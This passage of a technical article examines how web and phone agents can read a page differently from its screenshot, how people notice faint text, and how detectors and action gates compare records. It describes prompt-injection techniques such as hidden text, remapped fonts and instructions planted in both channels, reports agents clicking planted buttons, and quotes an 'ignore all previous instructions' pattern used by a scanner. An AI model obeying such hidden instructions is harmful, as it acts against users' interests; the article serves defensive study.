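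The click count fits two explanations. The agent may have received only the accessibility tree, in which case it couldn't have known that the button read "Cancel" and followed its input correctly. Or it may also have received a screenshot showing the right word, but followed the label in the tree instead. A reviewer could use the saved input to determine which of these very different faults occurred. To someone with only the screenshot and the click, either would look like the agent had misread the button.

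MERJ advises companies on their websites, and the article recommends accessibility work that would prevent this failure. Zecchini also warns that the results depend on the model version, so a scenario that failed in December may pass with a newer model, which may fail at something else. Still, the test establishes that a label no sighted user would notice can determine an agent's action. Roselli expects labels to get worse because people trying to improve a site's search ranking have already begun stuffing them with keywords.

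*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports a similar pattern with advertising. The agents ignored invitations to click that appeared only in the image, and clicked banners only when the page also included a text label, which was sometimes off-screen.

Korgul and colleagues found that a word in the structure can strongly affect what an agent clicks. They planted the same 35 instructions in a copy of Gmail twice, once with a button to click and once with a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links, and Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% and 9%. These agents received only the accessibility tree, so the button's appearance can't have influenced them.

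Their comparison of input types is less informative about conflicts, because the planted text was ordinary visible text. The screenshot repeated what the accessibility tree already contained and gave the model no reason to doubt it. On the calendar site, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9 of 104 attacks succeeded when the agent received the tree alone, and 11 of 105 when it also received screenshots. The difference is not statistically significant, but the samples are small enough that screenshots could have lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points or raised it by about 10. These results don't show that screenshots are irrelevant when the screenshot and the tree disagree.

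### When text and image disagree inside the model

Research on vision-language models, which take both text and images as input, has tested what happens when the two conflict, though mostly with photographs and documents rather than web pages. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models given an image and a contradictory passage usually favoured the passage, a tendency it calls "blind faith in text". The tendency was strongest in open models and weakest in Claude Sonnet. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that when a prompt misstates how many objects are in a picture, models stop correcting it as the true number grows. This suggests that models favour text partly because the picture is harder to read.

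Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate how strong each channel's evidence is from how much weight the model gives it. They collected 2,765 questions, each with a passage that supports one answer and an image that supports another. They then blurred the images in steps and replaced more and more of the passage's words at random. Preferences shifted gradually towards whichever channel was more reliable, and a simple sum predicted the shift fairly well:

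*s* = β_T·*e_T* + β_V·*e_V* + π₀

Here *s* is the log-odds that the model picks the text's answer, so it is positive when the model favours the text and negative when it favours the image. The terms *e_T* and *e_V* measure how far the text and the image each move the model when presented alone. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for a given model and type of material, and π₀ is the model's leaning given only the question.

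A model can therefore give images more weight and still follow the text. The figures for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, show this happening.

| Material | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document images | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

A product above 1 means that the text contributed more to the decision on average. The model gave images more weight on all three kinds of material, but on the photographs and scenes the text's evidence was strong enough to more than make up for its lower weight. This is unsurprising because the passage states its answer, while the model has to work out what the image shows.

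The document images are the closest to a checkout page. When they were sharp, the model leaned towards the image's answer, but the mildest blur that Barua and colleagues tried was enough to make it favour the text's answer. Reading a price on a screenshot depends on similarly fine detail, so the same agent might follow the screenshot at full size but follow the text after its software has shrunk the screenshot.

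Barua and colleagues tested four small open-weight models, scored two candidate answers to a single question, and did not run agents on websites. Their sum explains 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models but only 69% for Gemma3. The study doesn't support a general rule that agents trust text or that they trust images. A reviewer who needs to know about a particular agent on a particular page still has to rerun the step.

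### When both channels carry the same instruction

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which the channels agree on something harmful. Their benchmark pairs nine everyday phone tasks with 12 attacker goals, for 108 cases. They put the attacker's instruction in the screenshot, in the text description of the screen, or in both. In 30 cases, the attack failed in each channel alone but succeeded when both carried it.

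They suggest that the image ties the instruction to what is on the screen, while the text makes it easy to act on. Adding the separate effects of the two copies could produce the same result, without either channel doing anything special. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's log-odds of obeying start at −3 and each copy of the instruction adds 2. One copy raises the log-odds to −1, or a 27% chance of obeying, and two copies raise them to +1, or 73%.

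Some of the 30 may also be due to chance. An instruction that works 70% of the time as text alone will fail in 30% of single runs, and if the run with both copies then succeeds, the case will appear to need both. The 108 cases also reuse the same tasks and goals, so they are not independent tests.

To check whether repetition alone explained the effect, Wang and colleagues ran Gemini-2.5-Flash on four of the tasks. It succeeded 68.8% of the time with one copy in the text, 72.9% with two copies in the text, 27.8% with two copies in the image, and 85.4% with one copy in each channel. Text was clearly the stronger channel for this model. The advantage of splitting the copies is less certain, because four tasks with 12 goals each make 48 cases, so the gap between 72.9% and 85.4% is six cases, which could be chance.

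Duplicate instructions complicate the counterfactual test. If either copy is enough to make the agent act, editing only one changes nothing, and the agent appears to have ignored that copy. If the agent needs both, editing either one stops the action, and a reviewer who tries only one edit will mistake that copy for the whole cause. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer has to edit each copy separately and then both together.

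## What a user would have seen

The user's complaint in the checkout case is that anyone looking at the page would have seen $85. Knowing what the agent received and relied on doesn't settle that. Often nobody was looking, because many agents work in a browser on a remote server and people give them tasks so that they can do something else in the meantime. The complaint is then about what a person would have seen if they had been looking at the page during that step, which depends on the person and on their screen and settings.

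### Stating the viewer

A reviewer could check a more specific claim, such as "The $85 total would have been in view for a sighted person using the agent's version of Chrome, with a window 768 pixels high, 100% zoom, default colours and the page scrolled to where the agent left it."

Changing any of these conditions can change the answer. Suppose the digits of the total start 500 pixels below the top of that window and are 20 pixels tall. At 150% zoom, the window shows only 512 pixels of the page's height, so its lower edge cuts through the digits. At 200%, it shows 384, and the viewer has to scroll to find the total. Zooming in also leaves the page less width, which can wrap lines and push the total further down.

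What a user would have seen also depends on the browser. *XBIDetective* (Grewal, Graham and colleagues, 2025) compared screenshots of the same sites in Firefox and Chrome. Its scale of differences ranges from ones that users are unlikely to notice, such as slight misalignments, to missing text or images and sites that don't load at all. The 1,052 sites in the main test came from bug reports, so the study can't show how often ordinary sites differ. But a screenshot from Chrome doesn't refute a user's report that Firefox showed a different total.

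Which viewer matters depends on the reviewer's question. If the question is whether the user could have stopped the purchase by watching the agent work, the viewer is someone looking at the agent's window. If the question is whether the shop misled its customers, the viewer is a customer with an ordinary phone or laptop. The agent's window may be a size that few customers use. The US Federal Trade Commission's *.com Disclosures* (2013) advises advertisers to take account of the various devices that consumers may use.

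### Displayed, perceivable and noticed

"Seen" can mean three things, and each is harder to establish than the one before.

- The screen *displayed* the text if it showed the shapes of the letters, however faintly.
- The text was *perceivable* if the stated viewer could have made it out by looking straight at it.
- The viewer would have *noticed* it if they would have become aware of it while doing what they came to do.

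Text completely hidden by CSS fails at the first step. Most customers may miss a surcharge in small grey type under the payment button, even if it passes the first two steps.

The screenshot is the best place to start. If it shows $85, the browser drew it, whatever the DOM record contains. If it doesn't, a sighted person looking at the same window at the same moment probably wouldn't have seen $85 either, though the capture can leave out things that were on the screen, such as an open dropdown menu.

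A screenshot doesn't show how large text appeared on the physical screen. Letters 24 pixels tall measure about 5.5 millimetres on a laptop with 110 pixels to the inch, but only 1.3 millimetres on a phone with 460. A screenshot also doesn't show how bright the display was, whether sunlight was falling on it, or how long a message stayed up. The FTC lists duration among the things that make a disclosure effective, but a warning that appeared for a fifth of a second looks the same in a single screenshot as one that stayed for a minute.

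A phone's front camera often sits in a cutout in the display, and a full-screen app can draw behind it. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the screenshot can keep this content even though the camera hides it from the user. A reviewer who knows the phone model can draw the cutout's outline on the screenshot to see what falls inside it. If the agent ran on an emulator, a phone simulated in software, no camera blocked the display, so the reviewer has to decide which real phone the stated viewer was holding.

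### Measuring how faint text is

Contrast is the part of perceivability that a reviewer can calculate. The usual measure comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the W3C publishes:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the ratio runs from 1 to 1, for two identical colours, up to 21 to 1. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives it as

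L = 0.7152 G + 0.2126 R + 0.0722 B

The letters stand for converted values of the colour's green, red and blue levels. Each level is between 0 and 255, and *c* is the level divided by 255. If *c* is 0.04045 or less, the converted value is *c* / 12.92. Otherwise it is ((*c* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

Suppose text differs from its background by 12 levels in each channel. On a white page, the background is at 255 and the text at 243. Dividing 243 by 255 gives 0.953, which converts to 0.896. Because all three channels are equal and the weights add up to 1, L is also 0.896, and the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.946, or about 1.11 to 1. On a black page, the text is at level 12, which gives *c* = 0.047, L = 0.0037 and a ratio of 0.0537 / 0.05, or about 1.07 to 1. A 12-level difference produces the highest ratio between two dark greys, but even that is only about 1.21 to 1.

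The minimum contrast ratio is 4.5 to 1 for ordinary body text and 3 to 1 for large text, which starts at 24 pixels, or about 19 in bold. Whiting's *Understanding and Evaluating WCAG Contrast Requirements* gives the grey #767676 on white as a borderline case for body text. That grey is at level 118, so body text on white needs a difference of 137 levels, more than eleven times the 12-level difference in the example.

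The W3C method for measuring contrast in a screenshot compares a pixel inside the letter with the background right beside it. If the letter has hard edges, that pixel is two pixels in from the edge. In small type, a stroke may be only one or two pixels wide, and the browser blends its edges into the background. The measured contrast ratio is then lower than the colours in the DOM record would suggest, and closer to what the user saw.

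Text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1 can still be readable, because the threshold leaves a margin for people with poorer eyesight. The ratio is also based only on luminance. Pure green letters on white have a ratio of 1.37 to 1, yet most people would see at once that something green was there, even if they found it unpleasant to read. Grey text 12 levels from a white background is harder to notice because it has almost the same luminance as the background and no colour to distinguish it.

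### A test with 195 people

Li and colleagues, who study agents that operate phone apps, tested whether people notice text with that 12-level difference. They wanted to know whether a phone's owner would notice content that misleads an agent. Of their 195 participants, 186 looked at screenshots of an app with faint text near the top, and nine used the app on their own devices.

When they first viewed the screenshot, 88.7% of the 186 people reported nothing abnormal. The others mentioned things like a missing back button or an unusual layout, but nobody mentioned the text. The researchers then pointed out the text's position. Even with that hint, 37.1% of the participants couldn't make it out, and roughly another 21.5% needed a brighter screen or a magnified view. At six times magnification, 35.5% still reported not seeing it. All nine people who used the app completed their task without noticing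 the text. Once they knew where it was, two could faintly see it.

These results separate the three meanings of "seen." The screenshot contained the text for all 186 people. About 41% could apparently perceive it without help once they knew where to look, and none noticed it unprompted.

Although no one noticed, the true rate of noticing could plausibly be as high as 1.6% for the 186 and 28% for the nine who used the app. The results from those nine are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use on their own. The questionnaire asked people whether anything looked abnormal, which probably made them more alert than someone checking a calendar, but they were looking at a picture of an app and had no stake in it. The test also covered only extremely faint text. A pale grey such as #999999 on white has a contrast ratio of 2.8 to 1 and fails the WCAG minimum, but it is far easier to see than anything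 in this test.

Agents responded to content that people missed. Li and colleagues planted a button in altered apps, and an agent that works only from screenshots pressed it in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. Some small models often ignored the faint text, perhaps because their software shrinks or compresses the image more heavily. So a figure in the screenshot can affect the agent's action without the phone's owner noticing it.

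Reviewers are in a similar position to the 186 participants. A reviewer who glances at a screenshot to check that nothing is wrong will probably miss text this faint, and may conclude that the agent invented an instruction. A reviewer who already knows that the dispute is about a line at the top of the screen is more like a participant after the hint. If they find the line, that shows it can be seen, but they can't easily judge whether a customer would have noticed it. A colleague who hasn't heard about the dispute can give a better answer by describing the screenshot before learning what the dispute is about.

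### Viewers with other settings

The viewer described so far has normal sight and default settings. Many users have neither, and some of them get a different page. The table compares four viewers. High-contrast mode here means one that replaces a page's text and background colours with a few the user has chosen, as Windows contrast themes do.

| On the page | Default settings | High-contrast mode | User's own fonts | Screen reader |
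|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text on white | Nothing | The text | Nothing | The text |
| `$41` that a font draws as $85 | $85 | $85 | $41 | "Forty-one dollars" |
| $85 painted on a canvas | $85 | $85, in the page's colours | $85 | Only the fallback text, if there is any |
| A "Continue" button named "Start paid plan" | "Continue" | "Continue" | "Continue" | "Start paid plan" |

The third viewer has set the browser to ignore the fonts that pages supply. Firefox has this option, and some people use it because they find one typeface easier to read. On the checkout page with the remapped font, this person sees the stored $41 and has good reason to dispute a screenshot showing $85.

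High-contrast mode can reveal faint or white text, but not text hidden by `display: none` or zero opacity. Some other tools that people call high contrast invert the finished picture, which turns white text on white into black text on black. Text at level 243 on white becomes text at level 12 on black, so its contrast ratio falls from 1.11 to 1.07.

A screen reader user's experience of a page counts as much as a sighted user's, and the accessibility tree is closer to that experience than the screenshot is. If the agent also worked from the accessibility tree, it and the user may well have understood the page in the same way, even if the screenshot shows something different. A reviewer who treats the screenshot as the human view would then wrongly conclude that the agent had misinformed the user about the page.

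Screen-reader users usually hear only part of the accessibility tree, because they move around a page by headings, links or form fields and skip most of it. They can also miss changes. Suppose a user hears a total of $41, then adds postage, and a script changes the total to $85. A sighted customer may notice the change, but the screen reader announces it only if the developer has marked the total as a live region, an area whose changes should be spoken. Without that mark, the tree contains $85 but the last total the user heard was $41. Many screen-reader users also use some sight, so a reviewer who knows the actual user should ask them what they saw and heard.

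### How courts decide

US courts regularly have to decide whether a person would have noticed a line on a web page, because companies ask them to enforce terms that sit behind a link. If nobody can show that the customer actually knew of the terms, the court asks what a hypothetical viewer would have noticed. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a notice's size and format must let the court fairly assume "a reasonably prudent Internet user would have seen it". A marketing company had put its notice in tiny grey type just above a large green "continue" button. The court called the type barely legible and refused to enforce the terms.

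Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results in 2026. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC*, a man had subscribed to a video service by pressing one of two large red buttons, with a small grey "Terms of Service" link below them. Two judges held that the link was not conspicuous because of its position, small size and dim colour, and the clutter around it. The third judge found the link central, underlined and in a light grey that contrasted with the black background, and wrote that "[a] reasonably prudent person would not have missed it."

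The three judges disagreed about whether a user would have noticed the link, which measuring the pixels could not have settled. They weren't disputing what the screen displayed or whether a person could read it. The link may have been quite legible, since light grey on black can have a high contrast ratio (#999999 on black is about 7.4 to 1, well over the minimum).

In the Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), the court enforced the terms, though it called the matter a close question and noted that it had split district judges. It drew four questions from earlier cases:

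1. Did the page have other items that would draw attention away from the notice?
2. How close was the notice to the button that the user had to press?
3. Did its size or colour attract attention?
4. Was this the sort of dealing in which a person would expect contract terms?

The small type counted against the company, but the page was simple and the link was bright blue, directly below the button. The fourth question concerns the user's expectations rather than the screen. According to the court, someone asking for mortgage referrals expects conditions to apply, while someone buying a pair of socks does not. A reviewer can use the same idea, since a customer who expects postage is more likely to look for it.

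The evidence in these cases had weaknesses that a reviewer of agent records will recognise. In *Berman*, the defendants had recreated the images of the pages, and the plaintiffs disputed them. The Ninth Circuit assumed they were accurate because the company lost either way. In *Dahdah*, the man had visited the site three times on his phone, and the page's layout changed between his second visit and the next day, so a screenshot from one visit would have been wrong for the other. The court also relied on the page's automatic scrolling, which kept the notice and the button on the screen together as he filled in the form. A still image would not show this scrolling. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the recent rulings, advises companies to keep timestamped screenshots of each version of a page along with logs of what users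 did.

These rulings are limited evidence of what users notice. They apply state contract law, which makes the website's owner responsible for making the terms noticeable, because the owner controls the design. A finding that a link was inconspicuous therefore doesn't mean that most people missed it. None of the three cases involved an AI agent. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would receive "Terms of Service" as an ordinary link, whatever its colour.

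US regulators set a stricter standard for some disclosures. Public Citizen's *The FTC’s Unavoidable Clear and Conspicuous Standard* quotes the FTC's endorsement guide, which requires a disclosure to be "difficult to miss" and says that online it should be unavoidable. A disclosure fails that standard if people can avoid it by not clicking a link, however legible the link is.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) governs how sellers display prices for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Before asking for payment, a seller must display the final amount, including taxes, shipping and any extras the customer chose, at least as prominently as the total price. If the checkout page sold concert tickets and showed a bold $41 above a final $85 in faint grey type, the screenshot would prove that the page displayed the $85, but the seller would still have broken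 the rule.

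## Comparing the two records automatically

When an agent has taken thousands of steps, a reviewer can't compare the two records of every step by eye. Software can do the first pass by comparing the text in the DOM record with the text that OCR reads from the screenshot. This can show, for example, that the DOM record of a checkout page contains $41 where the screenshot shows $85, but not which figure the agent received or what the shop would have charged.

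### The comparison, step by step

1. List the stored text. For every run of text that the browser laid out, the program takes the characters, the box around them, their colour, size and opacity, and their place in the painting order. It also lists text without a box, such as anything under `display: none`.
2. Convert the boxes to screenshot coordinates. The program subtracts the scroll offset and multiplies by the number of screenshot pixels per page unit.
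3. Read the screenshot. OCR returns each word with a box of its own and usually a confidence score.
4. Pair the text by position. A stored run and an OCR word form a pair if their boxes overlap enough, for instance by half the area of the smaller box.
5. Compare each pair, ignoring differences in spacing but not in digits, signs or decimal points.
6. Label whatever fails to match. Text is *stored only* if OCR found nothing in its box, *shown only* if OCR found a word where the DOM has none, and *different* if both have text in the same place but the characters disagree.
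7. Test the cause of each label.

On the checkout page with the remapped font, the DOM's $41 and the screenshot's $85 occupy the same box, so the program labels them "different". It labels a $41 in a folded price breakdown "stored only" and an $85 painted on a canvas "shown only". Text whose box lies outside the screenshot should get none of these labels, because the screenshot provides no evidence about it.

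Pairing by wording instead of position works badly for short figures. *Design2Code* (2024), a benchmark for AI models that write web page code, pairs blocks of text by similarity and drops pairs that score below 0.5. One common similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both strings. $41 and $85 share only the dollar sign, so they score 2/6, or 0.33. A program with that cut-off would report one missing text and one extra text instead of a changed amount. *Design2Code* also tries merging neighbouring blocks. Pairing by position needs this step too, because a page may store "$" and "41" in separate elements that OCR reads as one word.

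Pairing by position can also miss differences in word order. The delivery page stores "Standard is cheaper than Express" but shows "Express is cheaper than Standard". Every stored word has a matching OCR word in its box, so no words are left unmatched. To catch this, the program also has to compare the stored order of the words with their order across the screen.

### What Chrome's snapshot supplies

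The snapshot command in Chrome DevTools covers most of the first two steps, if the recorder asked for the right things at the time.

| The comparison needs | Field in the snapshot | Supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Each run of text and its position | Layout text and text boxes | Always |
| Scroll position | Scroll offsets | Always |
| Text typed into a form | Input values | Always |
| Text colour, font size, visibility | Computed styles | If the recorder lists each property |
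| What lies in front of what | Paint order | On request |
| Colour behind the text | Blended background colours | On request |
| Final opacity of the text | Text colour opacities | On request |
| Window size and pixels per page unit | None | The recorder has to save them separately |
| Shapes that the font drew | None | Requires the font file |
| Text painted on a canvas | None | Requires the screenshot |

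Nobody can add the optional fields later, because the browser computes them from the live page.

Chromium's source code marks this part of the debugging interface as experimental, though Selenium's programming library offers the same options. According to Chrome DevTools, the exact layout of the text boxes may change between versions, so a team that keeps recordings for years should store the browser version with each one.

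### Testing the cause

When text is in the DOM record but not in the screenshot, the program first checks whether the text has a layout box, whether its opacity is near zero, whether its colour matches the blended background, and whether anything opaque at the same place comes later in the painting order. LayerX, whose font demonstration fooled eleven assistants, recommends a similar scan that includes checks for type smaller than 5 pixels, text positioned off the screen and an unusually large share of hidden content. Each of these also occurs on legitimate pages, so a match explains why the text is missing from the screenshot but doesn't show bad intent.

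In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) use rules to list the visible elements of simulated phone apps. They count an element as visible if its combined opacity is at least 0.05, at least 3 pixels of its width and of its height remain after clipping, and no opaque layer covers it. They also leave out text with a contrast ratio below 1.08 to 1.

They then tested the rules by hiding each listed element in turn and checking whether the screenshot changed. Of 10,571 elements on 240 screens, 10 left the picture unchanged when hidden, and another 79, all low-contrast text, changed it only faintly. So the rules were almost always right that an element affected the picture, though they had been written for that platform's apps. However, the contrast limit is far below what people notice. The faint text that nobody noticed unprompted in the test with 195 people has a contrast ratio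 of about 1.11 on white, which is high enough to count as visible under these rules. The same 12-level difference on black has a ratio of 1.07, which is too low to count.

The most direct test of whether an element appeared on screen is to hide it and check whether the rendered page changes, because this doesn't depend on knowing how a page might hide text. The test requires a live page or an accurate re-rendering, which a saved snapshot often can't provide.

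If the label appears only in the screenshot, the program checks what the DOM has at that position. A canvas, an image, an embedded frame or a pseudo-element would each explain why no ordinary text node contains the words. The program can identify all four from the snapshot, but the snapshot doesn't contain the words on a canvas or in an image.

A *different* label has more possible causes. The program should first repeat the OCR on an enlarged crop and check the times of the two captures, since a misreading or a late update is more likely than a trick. If the difference remains, it should examine the font. LayerX advises retrieving the font file and looking for abnormal character-to-glyph mappings in its tables, but this misses fonts with normal tables and altered outlines. The program can catch both kinds of font by drawing the ten digits in the page's font on a blank page and reading them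 with OCR, which tests the shapes themselves. If OCR reads the stored 4 as 8 and the stored 1 as 5, the font explains the whole difference between $41 and $85.

LayerX mainly recommends extracting the text twice, once from the DOM and once from a full rendering with fonts, and raising a risk score if the two texts don't resemble each other. This check would probably have flagged LayerX's own test page, where almost every word differed, but it would miss the checkout page, where two digits differ among hundreds of matching words. LayerX gives no error rates for any of this advice.

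### Detectors with measured error rates

Comparing stored text with rendered text is an old idea. *vWitness* (2020) used computer vision to check what a browser had displayed, but it couldn't recognise the text in some cases, such as a language bar on Facebook and a page with mixed font sizes.

The closest published match to the algorithm above is *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a tool that looks for hidden instructions to AI systems. It crops the box of each text node from a picture of the web page, runs OCR on the crop and lists the stored words that OCR did not find. To save time, it checks only text that resembles one of ten suspicious phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions".

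Murray built 26 test documents that hid text in nine different ways, and PhantomLint found the hidden text in all of them. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. It flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference (0.092%), and all three were false alarms caused by OCR errors.

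These figures are better than we should expect from a general comparison. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for well-known prompts, the kind of text the phrase list is designed to catch. The false-alarm rate is low partly because the tool ignores every OCR error that isn't near a suspicious phrase. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none, so either the authors had removed them from the final versions or the tool missed them.

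PhantomLint also wouldn't help with the checkout page. "$41" doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so the tool would never run OCR on it. For the same reason, it would probably fail to flag the LayerX page, whose dangerous instructions appear only in the pixels.

Han tested a simpler check inside WebFovea, an agent that reads values from screenshots. The check uses a tool called `read_text`, which returns up to 600 characters of DOM text near a label the model names. Han instructed the model in the prompt to call the tool once before answering with a specific value. The model used it in five of six tasks chosen to test it, but the tool fixed no failures. It also caused no new ones, so Han kept it, with a limit of five calls per task.

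The cause seems to have been how the tool found the text. The model searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements on the page. "Total" on a checkout page could match the subtotal, a column heading and the final amount, and reading the wrong one correctly would not confirm the figure in the screenshot. A tool that started from the figure's position in the screenshot would avoid this. Five uses are also too few to show that such a check never helps, since a tool that fixed a third of the tasks it was used on would still fail five times in a row about 13% of the time. Han lists checking screenshot values with OCR as future work.

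### Where reading pixels fails

The comparison treats the OCR text as what the screen showed, so each kind of OCR error produces a different kind of false label. Xu and Wang counted the errors of a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 1,007 screenshots containing 38,579 elements.

| Reader's error | How often | False label it would cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed element | 8,514 elements (22.1%) | Stored only |
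| Wrong text | 1,297 elements (3.4%) | Different |
| Element that matches nothing on the screen | 17.2% of the reader's output | Shown only |

The model got 25.6% of elements wrong, including a few misread switches and checkboxes. A better model would make fewer mistakes. Xu and Wang chose a cheap model and half-size images, partly because they needed a model that made enough mistakes to study. The elements included icons as well as text. *MobileDreamer* (2026), which also extracts screen elements with OCR, reports a human check of 300 screenshots and likewise names missed elements as a remaining limitation.

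A different kind of reader is a better check on such errors than a second reading by the same model. When Xu and Wang's model misread an element in one session, it misread the same element in another session 73.2% of the time, against 30.9% if the errors had been independent. When it got the same text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases. If it reads $85 as $86, a second reading will most likely produce $86 too, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

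Using a larger image doesn't reliably reduce errors either. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family misread 15.6% of elements at half size and 17.5% at full size. Training the smaller model on about 2,000 labelled screenshots cut its error rate to 1.6%, although it still misread 7.6% of elements on apps missing from the training set.

Current models read clean text well until it becomes very small. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that most of the models it tested through commercial interfaces read at least 90% of characters correctly down to a text height of about 5 pixels, while older ones such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 needed 6 to 8 pixels. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read only 27% correctly. Even 90% accuracy is too low for prices, because a three-character price would be read correctly only 73% of the time (0.9³) if errors were independent. The program should therefore read the original screenshot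 to determine what the display showed, and use the resized copy only to determine what the agent could have read.

An average over all words can hide errors in the ones that matter, because losing one zero from a bank balance barely changes the accuracy for the page. *Render Before Reading* (2026) had three models transcribe pictures of text and separately scored words containing digits, email addresses or web links. Many of the errors were in long numbers, where the models repeated digits, swapped them or miscounted zeros.

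Vision-language models can also write what they expect instead of what the image shows. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed Greek and Arabic texts and compared five such models with two traditional OCR systems. Every model's output differed more from the displayed text than either traditional system's. This tendency matters here because the screenshot and the DOM often conflict over text that looks wrong in context. The program shouldn't show the DOM text to the model that reads the screenshot, because the model might copy $41 from it and hide the conflict.

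Traditional OCR also misreads small text, icons and thumbnails, according to *Coati* (2026), which describes a phone agent. Letting OCR overwrite the vision model's reading improved the results overall but replaced some correct readings with wrong ones. The final version never overwrites the model's text, but asks the model to read the screen again if OCR confirms fewer than 30% of its texts. This check catches a reading of the wrong image, but not a single wrong price in an otherwise correct reading.

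OCR can also detect text that no person could see. The OCR program in PhantomLint can read text one level away from pure white on a white page, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first to avoid counting this text as visible.

The strongest general models still make most of their simple mistakes on images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and close variants of a question. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The questions involve general image tasks, such as counting mugs without steam, and the set was built from questions that at least one model had failed, so the 73% is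 not an error rate for reading web pages. The results are still a reason to keep the screenshot crop with every alert, so that a person can check the model's reading.

### Three checks and one veto

A program that compares records during a session can also stop the agent before it acts. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes such a gate. Each action the model proposes has a fixed list of facts that must hold. Before a click, for example, the named element must exist at that position, fit the user's task and come from a source the system trusts. Separate programs look for evidence in the DOM, in OCR text from the screenshot and in the accessibility tree. The gate ignores anything the model writes about the page. Based on the evidence, it allows the action, asks the user or blocks it.

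Content counts as coming from a trusted source only if at least one of the three checks finds a trusted source and none finds an untrusted one. If all three checks find nothing, the content doesn't count as trusted.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on 60 harmless and 140 unsafe tasks that they had constructed. Half of the unsafe tasks contained planted instructions. The other half gave the agent a false belief, such as that a page belonged to an official site, without telling it to do anything. With only one check, 40% of the false-belief attacks passed. With all three checks, no unsafe action passed and all the harmless tasks went through, though the true rate at which unsafe actions pass could still be as high as 2.7%. In a smaller test with a live browser, the gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions but referred 5 of 35 harmless ones to the user because it couldn't verify where they led.

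Part of the gate's effectiveness comes from a list of trusted sites kept outside the page, so these results don't measure text comparison alone. In the checkout case, $41 and $85 both come from the same shop, so a rule about which sources to trust can't help choose between them. The veto would still work, though. If the user set a $50 limit, any check that found a higher total, such as $85, would stop the payment.

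Asking a model to decide worked badly by comparison. On other sets of test tasks, five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge let through 79% to 99% of unsafe actions. The most cautious version also rejected more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

### When multiplying error rates goes wrong

Using several checks has an appealing piece of arithmetic behind it. Suppose one check wrongly accepts 10% of bad cases and another wrongly accepts 5%. If they fail independently, both accept the same bad case with probability

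0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or once in 200. Zhang and colleagues give this product as an upper limit on the joint error of independent checks.

If the two checks aren't independent, their joint error rate is the first check's error rate times the chance that the second check fails when the first has failed. If that chance is 40%, the joint error rate is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, eight times the 0.005 expected if they were independent. The joint error rate can't exceed 0.05, the second check's overall error rate.

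Multiplying the failure rates of three checks to get the chance that all three fail requires the checks to be jointly independent. Zhang and colleagues state the result with only each pair independent, which isn't enough. If each check fails half the time, and the third fails exactly when the first two agree, any two checks are independent. Yet all three fail together a quarter of the time, while the product predicts an eighth. In practice, even pairwise independence is doubtful, because the browser builds the accessibility tree from the DOM, so a wrong figure in the DOM will usually be in the tree as well.

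An attacker who writes both the stored text and the pixels undermines the calculation more completely. The 10% and 5% apply to some set of test cases. On a page prepared to pass both checks, each check fails every time, so the chance that both fail is 1 × 1 = 1. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by attacking two checks together. All 100 attempts passed when they removed the protections they had added, and none of 300 passed with the protections in place. They conclude that having several checks is not enough unless each can withstand attack by itself.

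If a dishonest shop stores a price of $41, displays $41 and charges $85, the two records agree, so comparing them won't reveal the deception. The same is true when an attacker puts an instruction in both the text and the image, as in the MobileInject tests. Agreement between the records is good evidence against a hidden element or an odd font, but it is no evidence that the page's content is true.

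The veto also raises the false-alarm rate. If the first check wrongly flags 10% of legitimate pages and the second wrongly flags 5%, and their errors are independent, at least one check flags 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, of those pages.

### Why most alerts are false

Real conflicts are probably rare, so even a fairly accurate detector is frustrating to use. As an invented example, suppose 50 out of 10,000 steps contain a real conflict, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other steps. It would flag about 540 steps, and only 45 of them would contain a real conflict.

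| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No conflict | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

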